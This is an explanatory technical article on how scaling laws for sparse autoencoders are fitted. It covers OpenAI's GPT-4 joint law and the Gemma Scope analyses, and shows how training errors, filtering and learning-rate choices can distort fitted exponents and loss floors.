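# Methodological pitfalls in fitting scaling laws for sparse autoencoders

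## What is a scaling law for a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. At every layer, the larger network represents each token of text (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. The SAE expresses the vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, and some do. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a direction in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

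A scaling law is an equation that describes how a network's error falls as the network, its training data or its computing budget grows. Most scaling laws are power laws, according to the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025). In a power law, the error is proportional to size raised to a negative power, so each doubling of size reduces the error by the same fraction. For autoencoders, "size" usually means the number of directions in the dictionary. The survey also cites an earlier review of neural scaling laws in general that emphasized inconsistent methods and a reproduction crisis.

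### The network and its loss

Call the activation vector x, and let it have d entries (768 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model). The autoencoder's hidden units are its latents, and their number, n, is its width. In the older design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder computes how active each latent is:

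z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with one row per latent, the b terms are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The result, z, is a list of n activations. A decoder then builds the reconstruction:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction in activation space, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of whichever latents are active. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

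loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector x and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations times a constant λ, which pushes most activations to zero. Without this kind of pressure, a network with more latents than x has dimensions could just copy x, which would be uninformative.

Sparsity, or L0, is the number of latents active on an input, usually averaged over many inputs. With an L1 penalty, the experimenter controls it only indirectly, by trying different values of λ. Gao and colleagues instead used an activation function called TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The experimenter then sets sparsity directly by choosing k, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. A third design, JumpReLU, gives each latent a learned threshold and zeroes any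 activation below it.

Raw squared error depends on how large the activations are, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always predicting the mean activation. A normalised error of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than predicting the mean.

### Why researchers fit these curves

Researchers fit scaling laws for sparse autoencoders mostly because wide autoencoders take a lot of compute to train. Training compute grows with the product of the number of latents and the number of training steps, as Lindsey and four colleagues at Anthropic explain in the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Anyone with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a wider autoencoder and a longer run. Researchers can use small runs to find which split gives the lowest loss at each budget, then use the trend to guide the large run. Templeton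 and colleagues chose the number of training steps for their largest autoencoder, which had about 34 million latents, this way.

Scaling laws are also used to compare designs. At a sparsity of 128, Gao and colleagues plotted error against width for TopK and several other designs, and found that the TopK curve fell more steeply than the ReLU curve. A comparison at one width would show only which design has lower error at that width. A steeper slope implies that the advantage will keep growing with width, which is a much stronger claim and needs much more support.

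The most ambitious use of a scaling law is to judge how much of a model remains unexplained. If the error levels off above zero no matter how wide the autoencoder gets, the method seems unable to capture some part of the activations. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of this unexplained part may be unstructured noise. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) connect it to curvature in the surface on which the activations lie. Both explanations treat a constant from a fitted curve as a property of the language model.

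*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a reason to expect a power law. In its simplest case, each feature of the activations is either present or absent and takes one latent to represent. N latents are then best used to cover the N most common features, and the remaining error is the summed frequency of all the others. If the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), that error shrinks as N^(−α).

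In the same model, an autoencoder can also keep lowering its error without discovering new features. Some features vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and the autoencoder can cover such a feature with more and more latents, each responsible for a smaller part of it. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an autoencoder with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. They leave open whether real autoencoders behave like this. Still, a clean power law in the error is weak evidence that extra latents are discovering new features.

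### The joint law

The best-known formula for SAE scaling comes from OpenAI. Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4, at a layer five sixths of the way through the network, and fitted a single equation to the normalised error across widths and sparsities:

L(n, k) = exp(a + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The six parameters are a = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. (The paper's own symbol for the first is α, which other authors use for the exponent.)

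It looks worse than it is. Collecting the terms that contain ln n turns the first exponential into an ordinary power of n, and the law takes the form in which Zaher and colleagues restate it:

L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

where

- A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k)
- α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k
- B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

A(k) sets the height of the curve. In the formula, it equals the reducible error of an autoencoder with one latent, but nobody trains such an autoencoder, so A(k) has little meaning on its own. The exponent, α(k), sets how fast the reducible error falls with width. B(k) is the floor, the error the formula gives as n goes to infinity. Because η is negative, the floor drops as k rises, but only by about 18 per cent for ten times as many active latents.

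At k = 50, ln k is 3.912, so the exponent is 0.017 + 0.042 × 3.912, or about 0.181, and the floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.912), or about 0.19. Only 0.017 of the exponent is independent of sparsity. The rest comes from γ, the interaction between width and sparsity, so an exponent quoted without its k means little.

At k = 32, the same calculation gives an exponent of 0.163, compared with 0.181 at k = 50. Halving the reducible error therefore takes an autoencoder about 71 times as wide at k = 32, but about 46 times as wide at k = 50, so a small error in the exponent causes a large error in a forecast.

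| k | Exponent | Floor | Error at n = 16,384 | Error at n = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.507 | 0.419 |
| 50 | 0.181 | 0.192 | 0.480 | 0.390 |
| 512 | 0.279 | 0.157 | 0.362 | 0.272 |

At k = 50 and 131,072 latents, the formula attributes roughly half of the predicted error to a floor that adding latents cannot remove. The exponent of 0.181 applies only to the reducible part of the error. A pure power law fitted to the same losses would have a shallower slope because it has no separate term for the floor.

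OpenAI's paper gives most of the parameters to two significant figures, and rounding alone allows an exponent at k = 50 anywhere from 0.179 to 0.184. The peer-reviewed version, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), keeps all six values and plots curves for k = 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, but not 50, so 0.181 is an interpolation. That exponent became a reference point because Zaher and colleagues report their own exponents at k = 50 and compare them with it. Gao and colleagues restrict the law to small k, since reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches the dimension of the activation vector.

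The floor, B(k), is the level at which a particular formula flattens out when extrapolated past the widths anyone has trained. Zaher and colleagues describe it as the variance that no dictionary (stock of directions), however large, can capture at a given sparsity. But it cannot be the literal limit of what sparse autoencoders can do, because, as Gao and colleagues observe in a footnote, an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction, though it would be useless.

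### Two kinds of curve and three bodies of evidence

The joint law describes L(N), the loss as a function of width when every autoencoder trains until it stops improving. L(C) is the lowest loss reachable with a given amount of training compute, whether or not the autoencoder has converged. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fit L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084), where C is measured as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4.

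With unlimited compute, one could train every width to convergence, so for the same k the compute curve and the joint law should have the same floor. But the compute curve levels off at 0.09, while the joint law gives no floor below 0.157 for any k between 32 and 512. Both fits come from the same team and paper and use the same subject model, yet their floors differ by a factor of at least 1.7. This doesn't require a mistake in either fit, since each floor is an extrapolation and each set of runs followed its own training rules. Still, the gap suggests that a single published floor is not very reliable.

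Most of the evidence on SAE scaling comes from three sources. The first is Anthropic's 2024 work. Lindsey and colleagues varied the number of latents and training steps on a four-layer transformer, held the learning rate and other settings fixed, and tracked the best loss at each compute budget. Templeton and colleagues applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the best loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The second source is OpenAI's TopK study, which covers both L(C) and L(N), on GPT-2 small and on GPT-4 and its smaller relatives, with up to 16 million latents. Its loss values are not comparable with those in the two Anthropic studies, which define loss as squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. The third source is a 2026 study by Zaher and colleagues, who trained no new autoencoders on language models. They measured the errors of 844 JumpReLU autoencoders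 from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 2 models, and fitted a separate curve at each of 68 layers in two models. This study covers more layers than the other two sources, but most layers have only two widths, and the researchers could not control how the autoencoders were trained.

Lindsey and colleagues warned that tuning the learning rate together with the number of latents and training steps might change their trends. The warning extends beyond the learning rate because each point on a scaling curve is a separately trained network. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents may need a different learning rate and more tokens than one with 16,384, and a larger share of its latents may permanently stop activating.

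Suppose that, at k = 50, the training settings suit the narrow autoencoder, which reaches the 0.480 that the joint law predicts, but not the wide one, which stops at 0.41 instead of 0.390. The line between them is now flatter. With more widths on the plot, the same shortfall could look like a smaller exponent or a higher floor, even though GPT-4's activations haven't changed, and the points might still lie on a smooth curve. The plot alone therefore can't be used to distinguish a training choice that suits some widths better than others from a property of the activations. This raises the question of how much of each published exponent and floor is due to the subject model and how much to the way the autoencoders were trained.

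## How do errors in the measured losses change the fitted exponent and floor?

Of the two GPT-4 autoencoders in the example, the wide one stopped at a loss of 0.41 when it should have reached 0.390, so its loss was about 5 per cent too high. The effect on the fit depends on how far apart the widths are and whether the fitted curve includes a floor. The same 5 per cent error can lower one curve's exponent by 0.01 and nearly double another's.

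### The error-to-exponent rule

Take a study with only two widths, n_lo and n_hi, and fit a pure power law with no floor. On logarithmic axes this law is a straight line, and the exponent is its downward slope:

α = ln(L_lo / L_hi) / ln(n_hi / n_lo)

Suppose the wide autoencoder's loss is too high by a fraction e, so the experimenter records (1 + e)L_hi instead of L_hi. Then

α_measured = α − ln(1 + e) / ln(n_hi / n_lo)

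The correction depends only on the size of the measurement error and the range of widths, not on the true losses. An excess of 5 per cent over a 64-fold range lowers the fitted exponent by 0.0488 / 4.159, or about 0.012. An excess of 10 per cent over an 8-fold range lowers it by 0.0953 / 2.079, or about 0.046, which is serious when exponents are 0.1 to 0.2, whereas 0.012 is a nuisance. If the true exponent is 0.15, halving the loss takes an autoencoder about 100 times as wide, but a fitted exponent that is 0.046 too low gives a forecast of nearly 800 times.

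If poor training raises the measured loss by the same percentage at every width, the fitted curve is higher but its exponent is unchanged. Poor training biases the exponent only if that percentage varies with width. If the percentage is larger for narrow autoencoders, the fitted exponent is too steep.

Adding widths between the two ends reduces the effect of an isolated error. With seven widths, each double the last, a 5 per cent excess at the widest lowers the exponent from a straight-line fit by about 0.008, compared with 0.012 when only the two end widths are used. Extra widths don't help when the error grows steadily with width. If each doubling adds another 0.8 per cent to the loss, the excess reaches 5 per cent after six doublings and the exponent is 0.012 too low, but the points still lie on a straight line.

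Measuring the same autoencoders again doesn't expose this kind of error either. Zaher and colleagues recomputed the reconstruction error on a different body of text, and their Gemma exponents changed by a median of 0.003 for the 2-billion-parameter (2B) model and 0.0045 for the 9-billion-parameter model, which suggests the measurement is reliable. But at most layers of the 2B model, the two available widths differ only by a factor of four, so a 5 per cent excess loss left by training would lower the exponent by 0.035.

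Language-model research has a well-documented case of a straight line with the wrong slope. Two influential studies disagreed about how fast the best model size grows with the compute budget: one put the exponent at 0.88, the other at about 0.5. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the high figure and then removed its causes one at a time. On one of their two datasets the exponent went like this:

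| Setup | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the earlier study | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorter learning-rate warmup | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Optimiser settings tuned to model size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

R² measures how closely the points follow the line, and equals 1 when they lie exactly on it. It barely moved while the exponent fell by 40 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the first estimate ran from 0.82 to 0.85, so it didn't reveal the error either. The error was hard to see because the uncounted compute rose smoothly from roughly 10 per cent in the larger models to roughly 90 per cent in the smallest, and an error with that shape mostly tilts a line without bending it. These exponents describe the best model size rather than the loss, so their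 values don't transfer to autoencoders, but R² is just as useless there as a check on training.

### What a no-floor fit does to a curve with a floor

Even perfect measurements give the wrong exponent if the true curve levels off and the fitted one can't. Split the loss L into its reducible part, R = A·n^(−α), and its floor, B. Since L = R(1 + B/R), its logarithm is ln R + ln(1 + B/R). The first term falls with slope α. The second rises, because R shrinks as the autoencoder widens and B doesn't. Between two widths, the no-floor exponent is therefore

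α_no-floor = α − ln[(1 + B/R_hi) / (1 + B/R_lo)] / ln(n_hi / n_lo)

Zaher and colleagues call this the floor-attenuation identity. At a single width, it reduces to a local slope of α times R/L, where R/L is the share of the loss that is reducible. When the floor makes up half the loss, the local slope is half the exponent.

OpenAI's joint law for GPT-4 is close to that case. At k = 50, the floor B is 0.192, and the reducible part R is 0.289 at 16,384 latents and 0.198 at 131,072. B/R therefore rises from 0.663 to 0.967, and leaving out the floor lowers the exponent by ln(1.967 / 1.663) / 2.079, or 0.081. A no-floor fit between these widths gives an exponent of about 0.10, compared with 0.181 when the floor is included. The 0.10 is arguably more robust, since any curve through the same two losses has that average log-log slope between them.

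In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher and colleagues compare an exponent fitted without a floor to one fitted with a floor. They fitted no-floor curves at every layer of the two Gemma 2 models and found that the exponent at k = 50 peaks at roughly 0.15, about five sixths of the way through the network. OpenAI trained its GPT-4 autoencoders at that depth, but its exponent of 0.181 comes from a fit with a floor. Without a floor, the GPT-4 exponent is about 0.10, whether one uses the pair of widths common to all layers in the 9B model or the pair in the 2B model. When both fits omit the floor, Gemma's curve is therefore steeper than GPT-4's by about 0.05, not shallower by 0.03.

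The authors knew that the two quantities differ. They name floor attenuation as one likely reason for the remaining gap, and they add that OpenAI's TopK design gave steeper curves than the older ReLU design in OpenAI's own tests, which could also have raised its exponent above Gemma's. They call the agreement in depth suggestive and note that it rests on a single layer. These caveats are fair, but they treat attenuation as an explanation for a small gap. By OpenAI's own parameters the attenuation is 0.08, nearly three times the gap it is supposed to explain. (The two studies also normalise error differently, so even the like-for-like comparison is rough.)

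With-floor exponents are available for Gemma at six "showcase" layers, three in each model, for which Google DeepMind released autoencoders at three or more widths. For the three layers in the 2B model, Zaher and colleagues report with-floor exponents of 0.38 to 0.40 at k = 50. These are about twice OpenAI's figure, so Gemma is the steeper model in this comparison too. The no-floor exponents at the same three layers fall from 0.23 to 0.12. By the share rule, the floor would make up about 40 per cent of the loss at the layer with the highest no-floor exponent and about 70 per cent at the layer with the lowest. According to the with-floor fits, nearly all of the difference between these layers comes from the floor, as Zaher and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who saw only the no-floor exponents would conclude instead that extra latents reduce the reducible error about half as fast at one layer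 as at another.

That is a much better reading of the data, provided the floors are right.

### Why the floor is so hard to pin down

A parameter is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. At a fixed sparsity, losses at two widths are too few to identify the three unknowns of a with-floor curve (height, exponent and floor). For any floor below the smaller loss, some height and exponent make the curve pass exactly through both points. The table gives examples for the GPT-4 losses at k = 50, which are 0.480 at 16,384 latents and 0.390 at 131,072.

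| Assumed floor | Exponent required | Predicted loss at 1,048,576 | Predicted loss at 16,777,216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 0.316 | 0.239 |
| 0.10 | 0.131 | 0.321 | 0.253 |
| 0.192 | 0.181 | 0.327 | 0.274 |
| 0.30 | 0.336 | 0.345 | 0.318 |

All four curves fit the two points exactly. The exponent more than triples from the top row to the bottom, and a higher floor always goes with a steeper exponent.

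The full surface over width and sparsity has six parameters. Zaher and colleagues say that two widths per layer can't identify them, so they used fits without a floor at most layers. Each width has autoencoders at many sparsities, which gives far more than six data points, but the extra points show how loss changes with sparsity, not whether it levels off at a floor as width grows. They could determine the floor only under the assumption that the reducible part of the loss and the floor each follow an exact power law in k, and the estimate would then depend on slight curvature along the sparsity axis.

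A third width solves the counting problem. If the three widths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with losses L₁, L₂ and L₃ from narrow to wide, the floor has an exact solution:

B = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

The numerator and denominator of this fraction are both small differences between much larger numbers, so the result is very sensitive to error. In the table, the loss at 1,048,576 latents would be 0.316 with no floor and 0.327 with OpenAI's floor of 0.192, a difference of only 3.6 per cent. If the widest autoencoder's loss is 3.6 per cent above the best it could reach, the fit can therefore produce a floor of 0.19 where none exists.

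If the true floor is 0.192 and the widest autoencoder's measured loss is 5 per cent too high, the three-point formula gives a floor of 0.30 and an exponent of 0.33. The widths run from 16,384 to 1,048,576, the same 64-fold range as in the first worked case, so the same error lowers the no-floor exponent by 0.012 but raises the with-floor exponent by 0.15. The signs differ because a high final point flattens the no-floor line but raises the floor of the with-floor curve, and a higher floor requires a larger exponent to fit the other two losses. If the widest loss is 5 per cent too low, the formula gives a negative floor, which is impossible for a squared error.

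At two of the three showcase layers in the 9B model, the released autoencoders come in only these three approximate widths. Their fitted floors therefore depend heavily on the million-latent autoencoders, which Zaher and colleagues describe as among the furthest from convergence, because their training tokens did not keep pace with their width. Fitting nine sparsities together averages out random noise, but not an excess loss that all of the widest autoencoders share. This excess biases the fits towards high floors and steep with-floor exponents. Gemma's exponents of 0.38 to 0.40 are steep, but the fits can't show whether undertraining produced them.

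Data can constrain this kind of curve only loosely. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), a study of language-model scaling laws, presents an algorithm that searches the whole parameter space for every fit whose error is close to the smallest possible. For a power law plus a constant in one variable, the form used here, these fits make up a long, curved region in the space of floor, height and exponent, though that example used a loose tolerance to make the shape visible. In a separate synthetic example, two fits within 1 per cent of the optimum were extrapolated to 300 times the range of the data, and their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four sets of real training runs, the compute estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146 among fits that matched the data at least as well as the one a standard procedure returned, partly because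 that procedure hadn't found the best fit.

The best-known real example is Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 scaling study of language models. Its formula has a floor plus one power law in the number of parameters and another in the number of training tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the losses of about 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published figure and fitted the same formula again. The floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82, and the exponent for training tokens rose from 0.285 to 0.366. The floor and exponent also rise together in the table above. The two fits differed because the original team had averaged the mismatch over data points instead of summing it, which made its values so small that the fitting program stopped too early.

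The early stop also made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. When Besiroglu and colleagues fitted 240 runs, their standard errors were 0.02 for each exponent and 0.03 for the floor. By comparison, a Gemma layer with three widths has a few dozen autoencoders at most, and those at each width share a training budget.

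Rounding the published parameters also introduced errors. The Chinchilla paper printed an exponent of 0.2849 as 0.28, which changes the token term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The rounding of OpenAI's parameters can shift the reducible loss by about 3 per cent at k = 50 and 131,072 latents.

### Dropping the points that break the law

Some of the Gemma losses rise with width, which no curve of this family allows. Before fitting the showcase layers, Zaher and colleagues put the data through three filters:

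- a rising-loss filter, which removes widths whose loss is higher than that of a narrower autoencoder at the same sparsity
- a steepening filter, which removes widths where the local exponent is implausible or increases with width
- a cross-sparsity filter, which removes values of k that break the steady change of the exponent with k

Filtering left 193 of the 212 combinations of layer, width and sparsity (91 per cent). The rising-loss filter removed 9 and the steepening filter removed 10, which accounts for all 19 missing points. These counts therefore seem to exclude any points removed when the cross-sparsity filter dropped three values of k. The removed points were concentrated at the two largest widths, about 524,000 and one million latents.

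If a researcher removes the observations that contradict a curve and then fits the curve to the rest, a good fit is no longer evidence for the curve. The widest autoencoders provide most of the information about the floor, so removing 9 per cent of the points can remove a much larger share of that information if those points come from the widest autoencoders.

The paper responds that its filters follow from the formula. If A, α and B are all positive, the loss can't rise with width, so no parameter values are consistent with a rising point. The paper also applies the same filters to all 68 layers without layer-specific tuning, and notes that the dropped points are where Gemma Scope's training was thinnest. It checks the exponents independently of the fitted surface by computing a simple slope between the two common widths, which agrees with the no-floor fit to within 0.01 wherever both exist.

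The rising-loss filter is best defended as a way to remove bad data, but it is a poor test for undertraining. A million-latent autoencoder with a higher loss than a narrower one at the same sparsity is probably undrtrained and should be excluded from the fit, but an undertrained autoencoder can also have a lower loss than the narrower one. In OpenAI's formula at k = 50, the loss falls by about 5 per cent between 524,288 and 1,048,576 latents, so the wider autoencoder's loss must be more than 5.6 per cent above the predicted value to exceed the narrower one's. At a layer where the next width down is 131,072, it must be 19 per cent above. The 5 per cent excess that moved the floor from 0.19 to 0.30 would pass the filter in both cases.

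The steepening filter is harder to defend because it can create a floor where none exists. Steepening does contradict the formula, since a curve with a floor always gets flatter on logarithmic axes, but noise can also cause it. If the true curve were a pure power law, noise would make the measured local slope vary in both directions. Removing only the steepening would leave data that flatten, and the fit would then include a floor.

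The filter also affects the paper's main result, which predicts each layer's exponent from the curvature of its activations. At the first two layers of the 9B model, the wider of the two common autoencoders has the higher loss at k = 50. The filter removes it, so no slope can be fitted for those layers. Excluding them raises the R² for predicting left-out layers from 0.87 to 0.94 for curvature alone, and from 0.81 to 0.98 for all four geometric measures together. Curvature is the strongest single predictor either way, so the finding holds, but dropping two of 42 layers makes the four-measure model look much better.

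Language-model studies often drop points too. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling papers, lists teams that removed their smallest models, their early checkpoints or runs that performed badly. It also refitted several datasets without the largest models, and the predicted best ratio of training data to model size shifted substantially. In their Chinchilla replication, Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with unusually high losses, but they reported their comparison with DeepMind's parameters both with and without those runs, and the conclusion held. Fitting the Gemma showcase layers with and without the filters would show how much of each floor comes from the filtering.

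### What carries over from language models

The survey by Li and colleagues includes OpenAI's autoencoder law among its 51 papers. It reports that OpenAI released training code, analysis code and trained autoencoders, but not the measured losses. It lists the fitting method, the quantity minimised, the starting values and any validation of the law as not specified. Such omissions were common, since only 28 of the 51 papers described their curve fitting. But they make the six fitted GPT-4 parameters harder to check than Chinchilla's five, which outsiders could at least compare with a figure.

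The fitted law can depend on the starting values of the search. On the recovered Chinchilla data, Li and colleagues got almost exactly DeepMind's published law when they started from DeepMind's published parameters, but a search from thousands of starting points found a better fit. Zaher and colleagues ran their with-floor fits from eight starting points, one of them OpenAI's parameter values, and kept the best result. This was a reasonable precaution, and they published the procedure and code, which makes detailed criticism of their filters possible. However, eight starts don't guarantee the best fit, and other fits may be nearly as good.

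Li and colleagues warn against fitting straight lines to logarithms, because taking logarithms exaggerates errors at small values. This distortion is small within a single autoencoder curve, where the losses usually differ by less than a factor of two. The shortage of widths is a bigger problem, because a typical Gemma layer has autoencoders of only two widths. The surveyed papers that reported a count used between four and several hundred data points, and most used fewer than 50.

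*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), however, tested how the Chinchilla results respond to a range of perturbations and concluded that Chinchilla's advice on dividing compute between model size and data is robust. This is compatible with the replication. Two of DeepMind's three methods had given about 20 training tokens per parameter. The third, the faulty fit, implied about 70, and correcting it lowered this to about 20, even though the floor and exponents changed.

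Advice of that kind depends on where the loss is lowest among runs similar to those the team had already trained, whereas estimating a floor requires extrapolating far beyond them. For autoencoders, the comparably robust results are the best split between width and training steps at a given budget, and the loss at a width between two trained ones. OpenAI's formula can predict both well even if 0.181 and 0.192 are each quite inaccurate, because errors in the exponent and the floor largely cancel within the range of the data.

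## Does the learning rate have to be tuned at every width?

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves an autoencoder's weights. A rate that is too low leaves the weights far from their best values when the training tokens run out, while one that is too high makes them overshoot repeatedly, so the loss settles above its minimum or diverges. The best rate falls as an autoencoder gets wider, so no single rate suits every point on a scaling curve. A somewhat wrong rate usually moves an exponent fitted without a floor by about 0.01, but it can move a fitted floor by half its value or produce one where none exists. Tuning at every width therefore matters more when the curve is used to estimate a floor.

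### How the best rate changes with width

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders at six widths, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, with seven learning rates at each. The largest learning rate at which training converged was proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents. By this rule, the rate falls eightfold as the width grows 64-fold, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents. The widths they plotted cover only the first twofold drop, and the remaining fourfold drop is extrapolated.

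The best learning rate can be smaller than the largest one that converges. OpenAI's team found that the best rate for L(N), where every autoencoder trains until it stops improving, is about a quarter of the best rate for L(C), where compute is limited. Higher rates make faster progress. The slowest series in the sweep needed 7.9 billion tokens to converge at the lowest rate and 2.0 billion at the highest. Under the 1/√n rule, a 16-fold change in width also changes the best rate by a factor of four, so using the same rates for both curves would mistune one of them about as badly as ignoring that change in width.

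OpenAI's paper presents the 1/√n scaling of the learning rate as an observation. Sampling noise is one plausible explanation. If k of n latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on a fraction k/n of tokens. With k = 32 and OpenAI's usual batch of 131,072 tokens, the average latent is active on 256 tokens per training step at 16,384 latents, but only 4 at 1,048,576. Averaging over 64 times fewer tokens makes each latent's update about eight times noisier, and a learning rate one-eighth as large would compensate.

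Mixture-of-experts language models offer a partial test, since they send each token to only a few of their sub-networks ("experts"). *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) found that, at equal compute, the best learning rate falls as the active share of the network falls, which fits the explanation. But *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) tested the square-root version directly and found that it didn't help. With 4 of 64 experts active, the rule gives the experts a quarter of the main learning rate. Using a single rate for the whole model led to a lower loss, even after the researchers retuned the main rate for each setup. This result doesn't contradict OpenAI's measurement, because an autoencoder has no separate main network to compare with, but it leaves 1/√n without a settled explanation, which makes extrapolating it riskier.

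### What a single rate does to the curve

In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the best learning rate for small language models fell from 0.003 to 0.001 as the models got wider. Reusing the narrow model's rate at the larger width raised the loss by 1.1 to 8.7 per cent, depending on the architecture. That loss measures error in predicting text, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect on reconstruction error.

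As an illustration, suppose that the wrong rate costs 3 per cent, and that OpenAI's joint law at k = 50 gives the true losses at 16,384, 131,072 and 1,048,576 latents. The error-to-exponent rule and the three-point floor formula then give:

| Rate suits | Loss 3% too high at | No-floor exponent | With-floor exponent | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every width | None | 0.092 | 0.181 | 0.192 |
| Narrowest | Widest | 0.085 | 0.264 | 0.266 |
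| Widest | Narrowest | 0.099 | 0.252 | 0.237 |
| Middle | Both ends | 0.092 | 0.335 | 0.285 |

Without a floor, extra loss at the wide end lowers the exponent, and extra loss at the narrow end raises it. Both changes are small, and they cancel if the extra loss is the same at both ends. With a floor, the exponent rises in all three cases, because extra loss at either end makes the curve sag in the middle on logarithmic axes, and the fit can only reproduce the sag by raising the floor. In the table, the widths on either side of the best-tuned one are assumed to be unaffected unless listed, which is a simplification.

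The same thing can happen when there is no floor. A pure power law with an exponent of 0.10 that starts at 0.480 gives losses of 0.480, 0.390 and 0.317 at these widths. If the learning rate is right for the middle width but raises the loss by 2 per cent at the smallest and largest, the measured losses are 0.490, 0.390 and 0.323. An error of that size would be hard to notice in a plot, but the three-point formula then gives a floor of 0.19 and an exponent of 0.19. These are close to OpenAI's published values, but OpenAI swept its learning rates, so this example is not evidence that its floor is an artefact.

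Narrow autoencoders take less compute to tune, so a fixed learning rate is often chosen on them and is then too high for wide ones. In the worst case, training diverges, which is easy to notice. A rate chosen for the widest autoencoder is too low for narrow ones, and the effect depends on how long each width is trained. If every width trains to convergence, the narrow runs mostly just take longer. If every width gets the same number of tokens, the narrow runs may stop before they converge, which makes a power law fitted without a floor term too steep.

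### What the published studies did

For its largest autoencoders, OpenAI extrapolated learning rates from small-scale sweeps. This is much better than using one rate at every width, though Gao and colleagues call the individual fits noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the sweeps were coarse. In their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small, for example, neighbouring rates differed by a factor of two, while under the 1/√n rule the best rate falls by only a factor of 1.4 with each doubling of width. A grid that coarse can include the best rate at one width and miss it at the next, although these errors partly average out over many widths.

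An error in the extrapolated trend is more worrying because it grows with width. Suppose the best learning rate falls as n^(−0.5), but a coarse sweep up to 65,536 latents yields n^(−0.4). The extrapolated rate would be 32 per cent too high at one million latents and 74 per cent too high at 16 million.

Anthropic's April 2024 scaling study held the learning rate fixed, which Lindsey and colleagues warned might affect the trends. In the same update from the Transformer Circuits Thread, Conerly and four colleagues describe Anthropic's ordinary training recipe, in which the rate "varies based on scaling laws", with 0.00005 as a reasonable default. The scaling study may have kept the rate fixed to make the sweep manageable or the comparison simple, but the update doesn't give a reason.

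In their work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues also used a fixed learning rate for the sweep that produced their scaling curves. They then took the best combination of width and training steps at each of several compute budgets and swept the learning rate for it. The best rate fell approximately as a power law in compute. For the larger runs, they extrapolated this trend, tried a narrow range of rates around the prediction and kept the one with the lowest loss.

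This is a sensible way to train a good 34-million-latent autoencoder, but it gives weaker support for the published curve, because the second sweep shows that the fixed rate could not have been best at every budget. The team also used the fixed-rate sweep to choose the widths and training lengths at which it later tuned the rate, so any bias in that choice carried over. The team reported that the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, and a joint sweep might have changed that balance. Outsiders can't easily work out by how much, since Anthropic left the units off some of its plots.

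A trend in compute also combines the effects of width and training length, because larger compute budgets usually increase both. In mixture-of-experts language models, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) adjusts the peak learning rate for training length with a cube-root rule, separately from its adjustment for width. The two effects can't be separated in Anthropic's trend, so it provides little evidence about the best learning rate for a study that changes only width.

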